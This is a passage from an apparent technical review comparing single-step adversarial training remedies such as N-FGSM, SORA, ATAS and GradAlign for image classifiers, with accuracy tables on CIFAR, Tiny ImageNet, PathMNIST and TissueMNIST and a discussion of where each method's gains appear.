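NuAT has the highest score of any single-step method on CIFAR-10 but scores below plain FGSM on the other two datasets. Its penalty weight may be responsible. Teymourian and colleagues found that NuAT's usual weight of 4, which suits datasets with about ten classes, made training fail on datasets with more. With a weight of 1, NuAT was among the best single-step methods on CIFAR-100 with three of four networks. Pan and Yao do not report which weight they used.

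The search along the step has the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 (66.8%) and Tiny ImageNet (59.8%), but its robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is only 11.9%, compared with 14.9% for plain FGSM. This trade-off is expected because the search stops at the first misclassified point and so trains on weaker examples.

### Adaptive step sizes in SORA's comparison

The widest comparison that includes ATAS and SORA is by Teymourian's group, which tested its own method against competitors. The group trained four kinds of network, usually with three seeds: ResNet-18, PreActResNet-18, a Wide ResNet, and SENet-18, a ResNet that also reweights its channels. Plain FGSM scores 0.0% on CIFAR-10 in these tables, so they show networks after a collapse, and the scores are not comparable with those of Pan and Yao.

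All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255 except for TissueMNIST, where it is 3/255:

| Dataset and network | ATAS | GradAlign | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 37.3% | 42.5% | 44.0% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 39.5% | 43.6% | 45.3% | 45.0% | 42.7% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 17.2% | 20.7% | 21.8% | 21.6% | 20.7% | 22.9% |
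| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 7.2% | 7.7% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 22.3% | 25.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | – | 14.8% | 15.8% | 15.4% | 14.8% | – |
| PathMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 38.9% | 42.4% | 48.4% |
| PathMNIST, Wide ResNet | 2.2% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 31.7% | 38.7% | 49.5% |
| PathMNIST, SENet-18 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 19.0% | 34.8% | 43.5% | 47.0% |
| TissueMNIST, ResNet-18 | 28.4% | 2.8% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 47.2% | 48.7% |

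On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, N-FGSM and SORA are within 0.3 points of each other with all four networks. On TissueMNIST, N-FGSM leads by 0.4 to 1.8 points with all four. SORA's clear gain in robustness is on PathMNIST, where N-FGSM, GradAlign and ATAS all fail.

SORA is not always the best single-step method, even on PathMNIST. With the SENet, ELLE scored 39.9% and SORA 34.8%, though SORA's score varied by 6 points between runs. But ELLE is no safer a choice, because the Wide ResNet trained with it gave every PathMNIST image the most common label. TRADES, a multi-step method, failed in the same way with two of the networks.

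The results also depend on the budget. On CIFAR-10, Teymourian's group trained a PreActResNet-18 at four budgets and measured accuracy under PGD-10:

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| N-FGSM | 66.4% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| SORA | 66.9% | 48.6% | 37.3% | 27.1% |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, SORA is 2.1 points less robust than N-FGSM but has higher clean accuracy (67.7% compared with 61.2%).

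For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, there was almost no lost robustness to recover. It scored 21.9% under AutoAttack after plain FGSM training, 21.7% after SORA and 22.2% after PGD-2. On PathMNIST the collapse returned, with FGSM scoring 8.0% and N-FGSM 7.5%, while SORA reached 25.7% and PGD-2 43.1%. Whether a remedy is useful therefore depends at least as much on the dataset as on the network.

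Some of the tables contain errors. They list an average accuracy of 33.0% on clean images and 44.0% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the abnormal-example penalty. AutoAttack counts an image as an error if the network misclassifies it without an attack, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot exceed clean accuracy. The two figures probably come from different sets of runs. The same problem affects one other network trained with this penalty, but none of the methods in the tables above.

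### Per-image rules in other groups' tests

ATAS does much worse in tests by Teymourian's group than in its developers' tests. Huang's group reported that it beat random-start FGSM by 2.4 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, but Teymourian's group, using a PreActResNet-18, found it 5.2 points behind. The change in which method ranks higher matters more than the difference between the scores.

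The two groups used the same constants in the ATAS rule, so another part of the set-up must differ. ATAS had low robustness but the highest clean accuracy of the adversarial training methods, 87.3%, which is typical of an attack that is too weak. One possible cause, which neither paper tests, is the scale of the gradient. The rule adds a fixed constant to the gradient norm, so rescaling the loss or the pixel values changes the norm relative to the constant, which changes every step size.

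The ranking of the checkpoint search also reversed. It was slightly more robust than GradAlign in the long training runs by Kim's group, but it is almost ten points behind in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Both per-image rules therefore did worse relative to simple competitors when another group trained with them. Neither comparison includes ATSS, which adjusts the step to the similarity between the noise and the gradient, and neither independently tests SORA.

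### What each remedy changes

The next table compares the single-step remedies. Costs are relative to plain FGSM training.

| Remedy | What it changes | Signal it uses | Added cost | Where its gain appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | Starting point; shortens the perturbation | None | Almost none | CIFAR-10 up to about 8/255, unreliably |
| N-FGSM | Starting point; removes clipping | None | Almost none | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, TissueMNIST |
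| GradAlign | Loss surface, to keep the direction accurate | Angle between two gradients | Nearly three times the time | CIFAR-10, most clearly at 16/255 |
| Abnormal-example penalty | Loss surface | Images whose loss falls under attack | Almost none | Rarely more than N-FGSM alone |
| Search along the step | Length, for each image | First misclassified point | One forward pass per point | Mainly clean accuracy |
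| ATAS | Length, for each image; starting point | Size of the gradient | Memory for one perturbation per image | Its developers' tests on CIFAR and ImageNet |
| ATSS | Length, for each image; removes clipping | Similarity of noise and gradient sign | Almost none | Its developers' tests, mainly on CIFAR-10 |
| SORA | Length, with one limit for all images | Change in slope along the step | Almost none | PathMNIST |
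| Weight reset | Network weights | Fall in accuracy under PGD-10 | A small PGD-10 test per epoch | Runs that begin to collapse |

The abnormal-example penalty neither helped nor hurt when Teymourian's group added it to N-FGSM to train a PreActResNet-18 on TissueMNIST. The results matched those of N-FGSM alone to two decimal places, on clean images and under three attacks. N-FGSM had already prevented the problem, and the penalty is zero when a batch contains no abnormal examples, so it probably never took effect.

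Multi-step adversarial training seldom collapses at the usual perturbation budget, so remedies for it have less robustness to recover. Their computational overhead is relative to ordinary PGD training.

| Remedy | What it changes | Signal it uses | Cost | Where its gain appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-adaptive training | Budget, for each image | Success of PGD at nearby budgets | Two to three times the attack steps | Clean accuracy |
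| MMA | Budget, for each image | Estimated margin | A boundary search for each image | Robustness at budgets above 8/255 |
| Friendly training | Number of steps, for each image | Change of predicted label | Fewer steps | Clean accuracy |
| FW-Adapt | Number of steps, for all images | Agreement between successive gradients | About a third of PGD-10's time | Training time |
| Learned optimiser | Length and direction, for each pixel value | History of that value's gradients | About twice the time | One to two points of robust accuracy |
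| BETA | Loss that the attack maximises | Score differences between classes | Nine gradients per step instead of one | Less robust overfitting |

PGD-2 is a useful reference for the single-step remedies because it corrects the direction with one more gradient and has no adaptive rule. In tests by Teymourian's group on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, PGD-2 was 1.7 points less robust than N-FGSM under AutoAttack, though its clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher.

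On PathMNIST, PGD-2 beat SORA by 3.4 to 8.7 points with all four convolutional networks. With the PreActResNet-18, PGD-2 closed 80% of the gap between FGSM and PGD-10, SORA closed 70%, and N-FGSM closed 3%. Controlling the step length therefore recovered most of the lost robustness on this dataset, but using a second gradient recovered more and took about 50% more computation.
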